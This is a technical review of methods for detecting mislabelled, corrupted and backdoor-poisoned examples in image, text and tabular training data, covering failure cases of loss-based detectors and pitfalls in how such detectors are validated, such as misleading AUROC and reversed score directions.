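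The Sphynx is a hairless breed of cat that an inexperienced annotator may mistake for a dog. Suppose a dataset contains 100 similar pictures of Sphynxes, 90 labelled "dog" and ten labelled "cat". The network learns from their shared features to predict "dog" with probability 0.9. The loss is then 0.11 for a mislabelled picture and 2.30 for a correctly labelled one. A detector that flags high-loss examples therefore flags the ten correctly labelled pictures, and deleting them leaves every remaining Sphynx labelled "dog".

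The input gradient is misleading in the same way, because it is larger for the correctly labelled pictures than for the mislabelled ones. The pictures are so alike that the network's outputs have nearly the same slope around each of them, so the size of the gradient depends mainly on the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability the network gives to the picture's label. This factor is 0.9 for the correct labels and 0.1 for the wrong ones.

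Bai, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Subclass-Dominant Label Noise*, study errors in which one wrong label dominates a subgroup of a class. They divided the airplanes in CIFAR-10 into flying and landed ones and labelled every landed airplane "automobile". This changed only 2.7% of the labels, far fewer than in most noise experiments. Yet an 18-layer network fitted the wrong labels early in training, so stopping early could not separate them from correct ones. Early stopping did work well with symmetric noise.

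They then built a larger test from CIFAR-100, using its 20 broad groups as the classes. In the group of aquatic mammals, for example, they labelled some or all of the whales as fish. DivideMix, a training method that fits a mixture model to the losses to decide which labels to trust, handled only three of the 20 classes well. In the others, its trusted set still contained many mislabelled images at the end of training. When 20% of all labels were wrong, which means every whale was labelled as a fish, DivideMix reached 70.3% accuracy, compared with 68.5% for ordinary training.

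Such errors are likely wherever a rule or a web search supplies the labels. Bai and colleagues found examples in Clothing1M, a set of over a million clothing photographs from the internet. One cluster consisted mostly of sleep T-shirts labelled "underwear".

### Confusions between similar classes

Wrong labels can be hard to find even when they are in the minority. Li and colleagues tested this by moving 40% of the labels in each CIFAR-100 class to another class from the same broad group, such as from one kind of tree to another. They trained ViT-S until it had fitted the labels, then compared their label-swap audit with other detectors. The table compares the resulting AUROC with their results for random errors, which were more numerous.

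| Score | 60% symmetric noise | 40% asymmetric noise |
|---|---|---|
| Label-swap audit | 0.993 | 0.935 |
| Same comparison using the final features | 0.935 | 0.796 |
| TracIn, five saved copies | 0.918 | 0.709 |
| Confident learning | 0.967 | 0.691 |

Confident learning went from second place to last. It scores each example with a model trained on other examples, some of which have the same kind of labelling error. If 40% of the maples in the training data are labelled "oak", a model will give "oak" a fairly high probability on a maple it has never seen. Only 56% of the examples confident learning flagged were mislabelled, compared with 95% for the audit.

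The audit found a much smaller share of the errors when the wrong class was similar to the correct one. On the dataset of 1,000 species, it found 97% of the random errors but only 49% of the labels that Li and colleagues had changed to a related species. On the human labels of CIFAR-100N, it found 54% of the errors between broad groups of classes and 28% of those within a group. Using ten times as many examples per class raised the 28% only to 34%, so a lack of data was not the main cause.

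Cleaning therefore reduces the number of errors in a dataset but also changes the mix. If someone deletes everything the audit finds in CIFAR-100N, about 55% of the errors remain, and the share that are confusions between similar classes in the same group rises from 35% to about 46%.

The errors that detectors miss are often on examples that people also find hard to label. When Li and colleagues trained a model on one annotator's label per CIFAR-10H image, 62% of the wrong labels fell on images where fewer than 90% of all the annotators had chosen the true class, compared with 10% of the right labels. The audit found between 11% and 18% of the wrong labels on these images and 39% of those on the other images. Asking one more person to check an image that annotators disagree on may not settle its label.

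### Mislabelled easy examples

Some mislabelled images look like the class they have been wrongly given. *Enhancing Sample Selection Against Label Noise by Cutting Mislabeled Easy Examples* (Yuan, Feng and colleagues, 2025) shows an airplane against a large expanse of sea, labelled "ship", and an image with a mostly orange background, labelled "orange". The paper calls such images mislabelled easy examples because the network predicts their wrong labels early in training.

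Yuan and colleagues measured distances between images using the network's internal features, the numbers it passes to its last layer. For each mislabelled image, they divided the distance to the centre of the labelled class by the distance to the centre of the true class. The median ratio was 0.83 for the easy examples, so more than half of them were closer to the wrong class. For the other mislabelled images, the median was 3.92.

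Wrong labels that a network learns early also do more damage than the ones that detectors catch. Yuan and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 with 20,000 wrong labels that depended on the image, and sorted these labels into five groups of 4,000 by how early the network had learned them. They then trained a new network on each group combined with the 30,000 correctly labelled images. All five datasets had the same noise rate, about 12%, but accuracy was lowest with the group that the first network had learned earliest. A detector that removes only the late-learned errors can therefore greatly reduce the noise rate but leave the most harmful labels in place.

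Their remedy, Early Cutting, checks the early-learned examples again with a later copy of the model, from about the time when overfitting begins. It removes an example if three conditions hold:

- The loss is among the highest 10%.
- The model's confidence in its own prediction is among the highest 20%.
- The norm of the input gradient is among the lowest 20%.

Under the third condition, a small input gradient is suspicious, which reverses the usual rule. When the loss is high and the model confidently predicts another class, the factor 1 − p is close to 1 for every candidate, so differences in the gradient norm come almost entirely from the slope of the outputs. A small slope means the image lies well inside the other class's region, where slight changes to the pixels do not change the prediction. A hard but correct example is more likely to lie near a boundary, where the slope is large.

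Early Cutting finds a few of these errors. On CIFAR-10 with 40% instance-dependent noise, it removed 300 additional images, 91% of which were mislabelled. Accuracy rose from 83.1% to 84.3%, but about 12% of the selected labels, more than 3,000 images, were still wrong. With symmetric noise, it removed only 98 images, and just over half were mislabelled. Yuan and colleagues warn that with severe noise or very unequal classes, the method may also remove correct examples of rare classes.

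In one comparison of methods, a detector's usefulness depended on the type of noise. MisDetect raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 4.7 percentage points over ordinary training with 40% symmetric noise, but by only 2.3 points with 40% instance-dependent noise. Selecting examples by their Variance of Gradients did not help at all with the instance-dependent noise.

### Damaged and irrelevant inputs

Damage to an input raises the loss only if it makes the label harder to predict. If a photograph is too blurred to recognise, the network spreads its probability over many classes, so the loss stays high until the network memorises the image. The network may still recognise the object in a slightly blurred photograph, in which case the loss stays low.

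An irrelevant image can also have a low loss. Suppose an online shop has replaced some missing product photographs with the same grey square. If all the grey squares are labelled "shoes", the network quickly learns that grey squares are shoes, and their low loss makes them very hard to detect. If their labels differ, they are conflicting duplicates, like those found in ImageNet using curvature, and their loss stays high, so they are easy to find.

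Yang and Weng (2025), in *Detecting Mislabeled and Corrupted Data via Pointwise Mutual Information*, tested several kinds of damage with a score that measures how strongly an input x and its label y go together:

PMI(x, y) = ln [P(x, y) / (P(x) P(y))] = ln P(y | x) − ln P(y)

The second form relates the score to the loss. If a model's probabilities were exactly right, its loss would be −ln P(y | x). With ten equally common classes, the score would then be 2.30 minus the loss, so ranking examples from lowest to highest score would give the same order as ranking them from highest to lowest loss. A negative score means the label is less likely for this input than for an input chosen at random.

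Yang and Weng used a second network to compress each MNIST digit into a short list of numbers, then estimated the score by counting neighbours instead of using a classifier's probabilities. An image scores highly if the images near it have the same label. When the label errors were random, the mislabelled digits had negative scores.

They then damaged some images and left the labels alone. Strong distortions that made digits unrecognisable produced low scores. Random (Gaussian) pixel noise and mild rotation or scaling left the scores stable, even though the noisy images looked much worse. Someone cleaning a dataset would want this, since a slightly rotated 7 is still a useful example of a 7.

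This result may not extend far, since the study used only MNIST and a linear classifier, and compared the score only with random selection. Pixel noise can have a large effect on colour photographs. When Li and colleagues added moderate Gaussian noise to held-out CIFAR-10 images, the share of images whose label differed from the model's prediction exceeded the true label-noise rate by 13 to 19 percentage points. Without the added noise, the excess was at most 3.9 points. On CIFAR-100, the added noise shifted the share by 23 to 46 points. These models had trained on undamaged images, and a network that trains on many noisy ones may learn to ignore the noise.

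### Deliberately poisoned examples

In a backdoor attack, an attacker adds a hidden cue (a trigger) to a small part of the training data so that the model learns to associate it with a chosen class. The trained model works normally on ordinary inputs but predicts the chosen class whenever the trigger is present. In some attacks, the poisoned examples keep their correct labels, so even a perfect check of the labels would not find them.

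A network can learn poisoned examples unusually quickly. Unlike random label errors, they all share the same cue and the same label, so their effects on the weights add up, as those of correctly labelled bird images do. The cue is also often simpler than any feature that distinguishes a real bird.

Li, Koren and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, tested nine backdoor attacks, each of which poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10. In all nine, the average loss fell much faster on the poisoned images than on the clean ones. For six of the attacks, the average loss on the poisoned images was almost zero after two epochs. A filter that deletes high-loss examples would keep these images, so their share of the dataset would grow. For example, deleting 20% of the data, all of it clean, would raise the poisoned share from 10% to 12.5%.

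Deleting the examples with the lowest loss is not a reliable answer either. Li, Koren and colleagues point out that the average hides some poisoned examples with a high loss, and that several attacks still work if only 50 or 100 poisoned examples remain. After about 20 epochs, many clean examples also have a low loss. Their own defence therefore has two stages:

1. Early in training, raise the loss of any example that falls below 0.5. Poisoned examples tend to fall below this level anyway because the network learns them so quickly.
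2. Set aside the 1% of examples with the lowest loss, and train the network against their labels while it continues to learn from the rest.

The second stage doesn't require finding every poisoned example. The examples share a cue, so unlearning that cue on a few of them weakens it for all.

A loss filter can keep nearly all the poisoned images it is meant to remove. A later evaluation, *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (Zhao and Wressnegger, 2025), compared five defences against six attacks. One of the older defences treats poisoned images as a form of label noise and treats the lower-loss half of the dataset as clean. On Tiny ImageNet, this half contained at least 95% of the poisoned images in every attack, so their share of the data nearly doubled. All six attacks then succeeded every time. On CIFAR-10, with an 18-layer network, the same defence removed between 42% and 86% of the poisoned images.

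Zhao and Wressnegger's method, HARVEY, looks for examples that are too easy to learn. It trains a reference model on the half of the data with the lowest loss and makes it unlearn the labels of the rest. After several rounds, the reference model has learned the backdoor and little else, so a low loss under this model suggests poisoning. A further step recovers clean images of the attacker's chosen class, which would otherwise be flagged because the reference model also tends to classify them correctly.

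HARVEY scores examples with a loss proportional to 1 − p instead of cross-entropy, where p is the probability the model assigns to the example's label. This leaves the ranking unchanged, but the new loss has a fixed maximum, so half of that maximum (p = 0.5) can serve as a threshold on any dataset.

With the 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, HARVEY found at least 98.5% of the poisoned images in each attack and reduced every attack's success rate to below 2%. About a third of the images it removed were clean, but average accuracy was 93.6%, compared with 93.7% without any defence. Anti-Backdoor Learning left one attack with a success rate of 56% and reduced average accuracy to 88.5%.

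However, networks do not always learn poisoned examples first. *BackdoorBench* (2024), a comparison of many attacks and defences, found that the loss on poisoned examples usually falls faster, but that for one simple attack it was sometimes no lower than the loss on clean examples. *Secure Transfer Learning* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) studied training only the last layers of a pretrained network. How quickly the network learned poisoned examples compared with clean ones depended on the attack. Many clean examples also reached a very low loss, because the pretrained features already made them easy. One detector that relies on poisoned examples having the lowest loss found none of them, even with 1,000 trusted images.

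A high loss and a very low loss can both be warning signs, but most good examples also have a very low loss. Data from untrusted sources needs a separate check for poisoning, because a clean result from a label-error detector is not evidence that the data is safe.

### Looking at internal features

If a network's outputs agree with a bad label, its internal features may still show that the example is different. In Bai and colleagues' experiment with mislabelled whales, the network learned to classify whales as fish, but its features still distinguished the two. They trained it on data with 20% wrong labels, froze all its layers except the last, and retrained the last layer with correct labels. Accuracy reached 81.7%, close to the 85.3% they obtained when all the labels had been correct from the start. With symmetric noise at the same rate, it reached only 73.4%.

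Their method, NoiseCluster, finds groups of errors by training the network well past the usual early stopping point, then clustering the examples in each labelled class by these features. It treats the largest cluster as correct and gives each of the others the label of the class whose examples lie closest to it. When 12% of labels were wrong, with most but not all whales labelled as fish, accuracy rose from 70.4% with ordinary training to 80.2%. On Clothing1M, it rose from 69.2% to 75.5%, though the best competing method reached 74.8%. Bai and colleagues say that the method could work poorly when the mislabelled examples closely resemble the correct ones.

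Chaudhry, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Label Error Detection*, apply a similar idea to medical images with two classes. Their detector, ALED, takes the features just before the classifier and reduces them to a few dimensions. One of these is the line between the centres of the two classes, and the others are random directions. It then fits a multidimensional bell curve to each class, using a method that can ignore a minority of outliers, and calculates

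Λ = (density under the other class) / (density under the given class)

A large ratio suggests a wrong label. Suppose that in one dimension, healthy scans are centred on 0 and diseased scans on 4, both with a standard deviation of 1. A scan at 1 with the label "diseased" has a ratio of about 55, so its features fit the healthy class far better. ALED averages the densities over several sets of random directions to make the result more stable.

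Chaudhry and colleagues report that ALED finds considerably more errors than confident learning on several medical datasets, without losing precision. In one example, further training on the corrected labels reduced test errors by 33.8%. They argue that a network's last layers overfit most, so its features should retain information that its predictions have lost.

In Li and colleagues' fitted image models, the nearest class in the final features, other than the given label, was the true class for at most 8% of the wrong labels. Fitting had moved the features of mislabelled images away from their true class. Bai and colleagues' whales may have fared better because they formed a large group with shared features, while many of the errors in Li and colleagues' datasets were scattered. ALED uses one bell curve per class, which also suits scattered errors better than a mislabelled subgroup, since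 a subgroup may need its own curve.

Features are no more reliable for detecting poisoning when only the last layers are trained. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues tested three detectors that look for examples with unusual features against two attacks. The detector that did best on the first attack found 72% of its poisoned images but none of those in the second. The other two wrongly flagged more than a third of the clean images in both attacks.

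Even a perfect cluster doesn't show whether its examples are mislabelled. If every landed airplane is labelled "automobile", the features may reveal two distinct groups in the automobile class, but a correctly labelled class can also contain distinct groups, such as vans and sports cars. A person can usually tell whether one is mislabelled by looking at a few images from each group, which takes far less time than reviewing every example.

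## How are detectors validated, and how far can the results be trusted?

To test a detector, researchers change some labels on purpose and check whether it finds them, or compare its flags with the corrections in a dataset that people have relabelled. They also ask people to review the examples it flags, or use it to clean a dataset and measure how well a model retrained on that dataset performs. A detector that passes one of these tests can fail another.

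### Labels changed on purpose

The simplest test starts with a dataset whose labels are mostly right. The experimenter changes a known share of the labels, trains the scoring model on the altered dataset and counts how many of the changed labels the detector finds. Since the experimenter knows which labels changed, AUROC, precision and recall are easy to compute at any noise rate.

When an experimenter tests a detector by changing labels on purpose, errors already in the dataset make its precision look lower than it is. Suppose 3% of 50,000 labels were wrong to begin with and the experimenter changes another 1%. A perfect detector would flag about 2,000 examples, but the experimenter would count 1,500 of them as false alarms and report a precision of 25%. The distortion is much smaller when the experimenter changes 40% of the labels.

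The way of choosing the wrong labels matters more. To imitate realistic errors, Li, Zheng and colleagues use the mistakes of a reference classifier. An example of class a gets the label b with probability

P(a → b) = η exp(T_ab) / Σ_{k≠a} exp(T_ak)

where η is the noise rate and T is the classifier's confusion matrix, a table of how often it predicts each class for examples of each true class. The effect depends on the units of T. If the entries are proportions, a class that the classifier wrongly predicts 30% of the time gets a factor of e^0.3, or 1.35, and a class that it never predicts gets a factor of 1. The errors are then spread almost as evenly as in symmetric noise. If the entries are counts, a mistake that the classifier made 30 times becomes about 22,000 times as common as one it made 20 times. Two experiments can therefore both describe their noise as realistic and differ enormously.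 In either case, a sharp photograph of class a is as likely to get a wrong label as a blurred one.

The type of noise can change which method looks best. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* compared ten ways of training on noisy labels, using PathMNIST tissue images. All ten did well with 20% symmetric noise. With 50% instance-dependent noise, co-teaching and some others held up, while methods that discourage memorisation or estimate the noise transition matrix fell behind. At 90% noise of either type, every method did badly. This is expected for symmetric noise, at least if the random label always differs from the true one. With nine classes, only 10% of a class's examples then keep the right label, while 11.25% go to each wrong class, so the right label is the least common.

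Brophy, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023), in *Adapting and Evaluating Influence-Estimation Methods for Gradient-Boosted Decision Trees*, changed 40% of the labels or target values in 22 tabular datasets, then counted how many of these errors a person would find by checking the 5% to 30% of examples ranked most suspicious. Checking 30% of the examples at random finds 30% of the errors on average, and even a perfect ranking finds only 75%, because 40% of the examples are wrong and only 30% are checked. The best methods estimated how each training example affects the loss on a separate validation sample. Ranking the examples by their own loss found nearly as many errors without a validation sample. A study that omits this baseline cannot show that a more complicated score is worth the added complexity.

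### Datasets relabelled by people

Human mistakes make a harder and more realistic test. For CIFAR-10N, three people relabelled each CIFAR-10 training image, and researchers treat the original label as correct. The mistakes are real, but the 40.2% error rate of the noisiest version is partly artificial, because that version uses a wrong label whenever at least one of the three people gave one. In the version that uses one person's label per image, 17.2% of the labels are wrong. If the three made their mistakes independently at that rate, at least one would be wrong on 1 − 0.828³, or 43%, of the images, which is close to the actual rate. In Food-101N, both the errors and their rate come from the web.

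The measured precision also depends on what the annotators were asked to do. Guo used two relabellings of ImageNet's validation images. Volkov's team drew a box around every object they noticed, while the raters for ReaL accepted or rejected classes that a set of models had proposed. The share of wrong labels is 11.1% under Volkov's relabelling and 15.7% under ReaL. Among the images that all 66 classifiers got wrong, the shares are 61% and 69%. A detector that flagged exactly these images would therefore have a measured precision eight points higher under ReaL.

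Unanimous failure is a crude rule but works about as well as a more common score. Guo also ranked the images by the classifiers' average probability for the label and selected the same number from the bottom. Of these, 58% were mislabelled, and the two selections shared 77% of their images.

When people have relabelled every image, the experimenter can also calculate recall, using the identity

precision = share of all labels that are wrong × recall / share of examples flagged

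The 66 classifiers all failed on the same 3.8% of the images, so flagging those images gives a recall of 61 × 3.8 / 11.1, or about 21%. One standard 50-layer network misclassifies about a quarter of the images. Flagging those gives a recall of about 63%, but only 28% of them are mislabelled. A reviewer with little time would choose the first rule, and one who must find most of the errors would choose the second. The identity is also a quick check on published results, since any three of its numbers determine the fourth.

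### Human review of flagged examples

Relabelling a whole dataset is expensive, so people often check only the examples a detector has flagged. In the 2021 study by Northcutt and colleagues, reviewers confirmed 2,916 of 5,440 flagged ImageNet labels as errors, or 54%. In a later relabelling, Volkov's team found an error rate of 11.1%, which implies about 5,500 wrong labels among the same 50,000 images. If both teams defined errors the same way, the earlier search found about half of them.

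Checking some unflagged examples as well gives an estimate of what the detector missed. An early test of this kind used WinoGrande, a set of short puzzles about which of two words fits a gap in a sentence. The researchers flipped 1% of the labels, choosing examples that had been easy for the model, and trained a simple detector on the probability the model gave to each label during training. The detector separated flipped from unflipped labels without error. They then ran it on the original labels, and two of them re-annotated a sample without seeing the labels or the flags. Of the flagged examples in the sample, 67% were mislabelled or ambiguous, compared with 13% of the unflagged ones.

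The difference between 67% and 13% shows that flagged examples were more likely to be mislabelled or ambiguous, but the detector flagged only 31 of about 40,000 examples. If 13% of the rest were also bad, it found about 21 such examples and missed about 5,200, despite its perfect result on flipped labels.

The same researchers also tested the detector on SNLI, a set of sentence pairs labelled by whether the first sentence implies the second. It flagged about 15,000 of 500,000 pairs. Of the pairs reviewed, 76% of those flagged were mislabelled or ambiguous, compared with 4% of those not flagged. These figures suggest a recall of about 37%. However, the 4% is based on only 50 unflagged pairs, two of which were mislabelled or ambiguous. Its 95% confidence interval is 0.5% to 14%, so recall could be anywhere from about 15% to 83%.

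Human and automated reviewers also miss label errors. In November 2026, Guo reported audits of ImageNet-A and ImageNet-Hard, two collections of images that earlier classifiers got wrong. One annotator labelled samples without seeing the given labels. In one part of ImageNet-Hard, the annotator's labels implied that 41% of the given labels were wrong, and correcting for errors the annotator missed raised the estimate to 57%. On ImageNet-A, the annotator found that 10% of the labels were wrong. Two models that can read images and text flagged only 4% and missed most of the errors the annotator found, so an automated reviewer can make a dataset look cleaner than it is.

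Reviewing flagged examples is least useful when the errors are systematic. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) audits a collection of 400,000 document images in which the boundaries between categories were never properly specified. The resulting errors are frequent and consistent across the dataset. A model trained on these labels learns the mistaken convention and applies it with high confidence, so the audit concludes that confident learning, AUM and the loss cannot establish the error rate, and that people have to review documents instead.

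Reviewers don't have to check every label to estimate the error rate. If 80 of 1,000 randomly chosen labels are wrong, the error rate is between about 6% and 10%, with 95% confidence, whether the dataset has 40,000 labels or 400,000. A random sample doesn't show where the other errors are, but the estimate doesn't depend on which errors a detector misses.

### Accuracy after cleaning and retraining

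Retraining measures whether the model improves, which is what most users of a detector want. It also accounts for differences in value between examples. The experiment needs a control, like the one Li and colleagues included, that removes the same number of examples at random.

The test labels must also be correct. In RVL-CDIP, the same errors occur in the training, validation and test data. The test set therefore counts a model's predictions as correct when they follow the mistaken convention, so cleaning the training labels could lower the measured accuracy while improving the model. Even with correct test labels, overall accuracy is not enough on its own, because it can stay high when a filter discards every correctly labelled image of a rare class, as happened on DermaMNIST.

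*Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) compares detectors by the share of label errors they miss, assuming that every detected error is relabelled correctly. Real relabelling is imperfect, but according to the paper, its mistakes should affect all detectors alike if they don't depend on the detector. This is doubtful because detectors find different errors. A person can easily correct a truck labelled "frog" but may fail to correct one species of snake labelled as another. The score would therefore overstate the benefit of relabelling for a detector that finds more of the difficult confusions. The number of flagged examples also has to be reported with the share of missed errors, because a detector that flags the whole dataset misses no errors.

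### Three million models on text and tables

George and colleagues ran several of these tests in one study, training about three million models to compare ten detectors on ten text datasets and nine tabular ones. The detectors included the loss, AUM, TracIn, confident learning and Variance of Gradients (VoG). The models were gradient-boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees, and linear classifiers on transformed inputs.

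A linear model's logit gradients are the same for every example, so for this comparison George and colleagues computed VoG from the gradient of the predicted probability instead. With two classes, this gradient is p(1 − p)w, where p is the probability and w is the difference between the two classes' weights, and it varies between examples because p does. George and colleagues also noticed that a small demonstration in Agarwal and colleagues' paper on VoG used a network with no nonlinear step. VoG cannot rank examples in such a network, so they think that result is inconsistent. The criticism does not apply to the experiments on deep image classifiers.

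Each dataset came in two noisy versions. In the random version, every example had a 30% chance of receiving a label drawn from all the classes. The draw can pick the right class, so only about 15% of the labels were wrong in the 15 datasets with two classes. In the realistic version, the labels came from automatic rules. One rule from the same collection, quoted by Chibane and colleagues, labels a film review as positive if it contains the word "pleasant". When several rules matched an example, it got the majority label, and George and colleagues dropped examples that no rule matched. The rules' error rates can differ greatly between classes. On a set of YouTube comments, they mislabelled 22% of one class and 4% of the other.

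For each detector, George and colleagues tried many settings and removed between 0% and 90% of the training data. They then rescaled the final model's test loss so that results from different datasets could be compared:

score = 100 + 100 × (loss after cleaning − loss with perfect cleaning) / (loss without cleaning − loss with perfect cleaning)

Perfect cleaning removes exactly the mislabelled examples and scores 100, while no cleaning scores 200. If the loss is 0.60 without cleaning, 0.40 with perfect cleaning and 0.45 with a detector, the detector scores 125. A score above 200 means that cleaning increased the loss.

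The detectors were useful on most datasets. Correcting the 10% of labels that a detector ranked as least reliable usually helped more than correcting a random 10%. Removing suspicious examples usually helped as well, if the researchers had clean validation data to choose the settings, though a few detectors did no better than random removal. The most consistent detector was AGRA, which checks whether an example's gradient points the same way as the average gradient of other examples. The modified VoG was among the best with linear models. But the detectors' results overlapped too much for any to be clearly best, and George and colleagues say they could not tune each method fully.

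The most important finding for readers of this literature is that most detectors did worse on the rules' errors than on random ones, and a detector's performance on one type gave no clear indication of its performance on the other. In the two-class datasets, the rules were wrong on about 21% of examples on average, compared with about 15% in the random version, which may explain some of the extra difficulty. The difference in noise rates is a less convincing explanation for the lack of correlation between the two types, because the scores already compare each detector with perfect cleaning on the same data.

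A better ranking improved the final model only mildly. George and colleagues suspect that it also matters how representative the remaining examples are. They measured representativeness by dividing the size of the smallest class by that of the largest, and found that most filters made the classes less equal in size. The detectors may have mistaken rare examples for errors or, as George and colleagues also suggest, missing an error in a small class may do more harm than missing one in a large class. Filtering each class separately to preserve the balance hardly changed the test loss on most datasets, but it may have changed the results for the small classes, which have little weight in an average over all test examples.

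Choosing the settings on noisy validation data removed the benefit of cleaning, and the setting selected most often was to remove nothing. Suppose the "pleasant" rule has labelled some hostile reviews as positive in both the training and the validation data. A model that learns this mistake predicts the validation labels better than one trained on cleaned data, so cleaning looks harmful. Users of automatic cleaning therefore need trusted labels to set the threshold, but as George and colleagues point out, they could train on those labels directly.

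Detectors worked better on datasets where their scoring model classified well, so a poor classifier is a reason to distrust the flags. The main benchmark included no images or deep networks, so it cannot establish which score is best for an image classifier. It does show that tests with randomly flipped labels can be a poor guide to how well detectors find realistic errors.

### Why a high AUROC can mislead

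AUROC does not depend on how many labels are wrong, but precision does. A detector that finds 80% of the mislabelled examples and wrongly flags 5% of the correct ones has an AUROC of about 0.96, if its scores for the two groups follow bell curves of equal width. The table shows its results on 100,000 examples.

| Wrong labels | Errors found | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 800 | 4,950 | 14% |
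| 3% | 2,400 | 4,850 | 33% |
| 10% | 8,000 | 4,500 | 64% |
| 40% | 32,000 | 3,000 | 91% |

With 3% of the labels wrong, 4,850 of the 7,250 flagged examples are correctly labelled. To reach 80% precision at the same recall, the detector could wrongly flag at most 600 examples, or about 0.6% of all correctly labelled examples. Many experiments use noise rates of 20% to 60%, where the same detector has far higher precision than it would on an ordinary dataset.

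A low AUROC can also be misleading. Bathula and Joshi report an AUROC of only 0.608 for their score on human labels, yet 94% of the 100 highest-ranked examples were mislabelled, so the list would be very useful to a reviewer with time for 100 checks. Average precision reflects this a little better. It is the mean of the precision values calculated at each mislabelled example in the ranking. Their score had an average precision of 0.645, while a random ranking would have had about 0.40, the share of wrong labels. Neither measure shows how precise the top of the ranking is, so a study should report that precision directly.

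Statistical significance is weaker evidence than either measure. In a dataset of 50,000 examples with 20% of the labels wrong, the average scores of mislabelled and correct examples need to differ by only 0.037 standard deviations for p to fall below 0.001. If the scores are normally distributed, that difference gives an AUROC of only 0.51. Among the 10% of examples with the most suspicious scores, about 21% would be mislabelled, compared with 20% in a random selection. A small p-value, like the one Agarwal and colleagues reported for VoG, shows that a score is related to mislabelling but not that it can find the mislabelled examples.

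### Checking a published table

Readers can sometimes catch mistakes in published results with simple arithmetic. Moturu, Muzammil and colleagues (2025), in *LiLAW*, propose a way of weighting each example's loss during training, and test whether the parts of the weight can also find wrong labels. One part is

W_β = σ(max(s) − β s_y)

where s_y is the probability of the label, max(s) is the highest probability of any class, β is a learned setting and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Suppose β is 2. If the model gives the label a probability of 0.05 and another class 0.90, W_β is 0.69. If it gives the label itself 0.90, W_β is 0.29. A high value is therefore suspicious. For another part, W_α, a low value is.

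The test used CIFAR-100 with 50% symmetric noise. The table gives some of the results after epoch 3. EL2N is the distance between the model's probabilities and the label vector, which has 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others.

| Score | Suspicious values | AUROC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| W_α | Low | 0.984 | 0.981 |
| AUM | Low | 0.968 | 0.965 |
| W_β | High | 0.972 | 0.309 |
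| EL2N | High | 0.918 | 0.316 |

Moturu and colleagues explain the low average precision of W_β by saying that it also ranks many hard but correct examples highly. This cannot be the reason. An AUROC of 0.972 means that, on average, only 2.8% of the correct examples rank above a mislabelled one. Average precision is lowest if those 2.8% are at the very top of the ranking and all the mislabelled examples come next. Even then, with equal numbers of correct and mislabelled examples, it would be

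1 − 0.028 × ln(1.028 / 0.028) ≈ 0.90

The reported value is close to what a completely reversed ranking would give. Suppose that n correct examples come first, followed by n mislabelled ones. When we reach the k-th mislabelled example we have seen n + k examples, so the precision is k/(n + k). Writing r for k/n and averaging over all the mislabelled examples gives

∫₀¹ r/(1 + r) dr = 1 − ln 2 ≈ 0.307

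The AUROC and average precision for W_β therefore appear to use opposite directions of the score. The other rows support this, because the two metrics are consistent for W_α and AUM, where low values are suspicious, but not for EL2N, where high values are suspicious, as they are for W_β. The calculation of average precision most likely treated low values as suspicious for every score.

A reversed direction does not explain every odd value. For Data-IQ, another score based on training dynamics, the paper reports an AUROC of 0.835 and an average precision of 0.975 after epoch 10. When half of the labels are wrong, the highest average precision possible with that AUROC is only about 0.91, which occurs when 83.5% of the mislabelled examples rank above all the correct ones and the rest rank below them.

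These problems do not affect the AUROC ranking, in which W_α still comes first. But W_α's apparent lead over EL2N in average precision (0.981 against 0.316) is meaningless, and the correct average precision for W_β must be at least 0.90.

### What a convincing validation reports

- The share of wrong labels and a table of which classes they move between, with at least one test on errors made by people or labelling rules.
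- The number of flags, their precision and their recall, at a threshold chosen without using the answers.
- A blind review of flagged examples and of a random sample of unflagged ones, large enough to give a useful confidence interval for recall.
- A comparison with the plain loss, measured early in training or summed over it.
- Test results after retraining, for each class and over several random seeds, with checked test labels and a control that removes random examples.
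- The number of trusted labels used for tuning, and the result of simply adding them to the training data.
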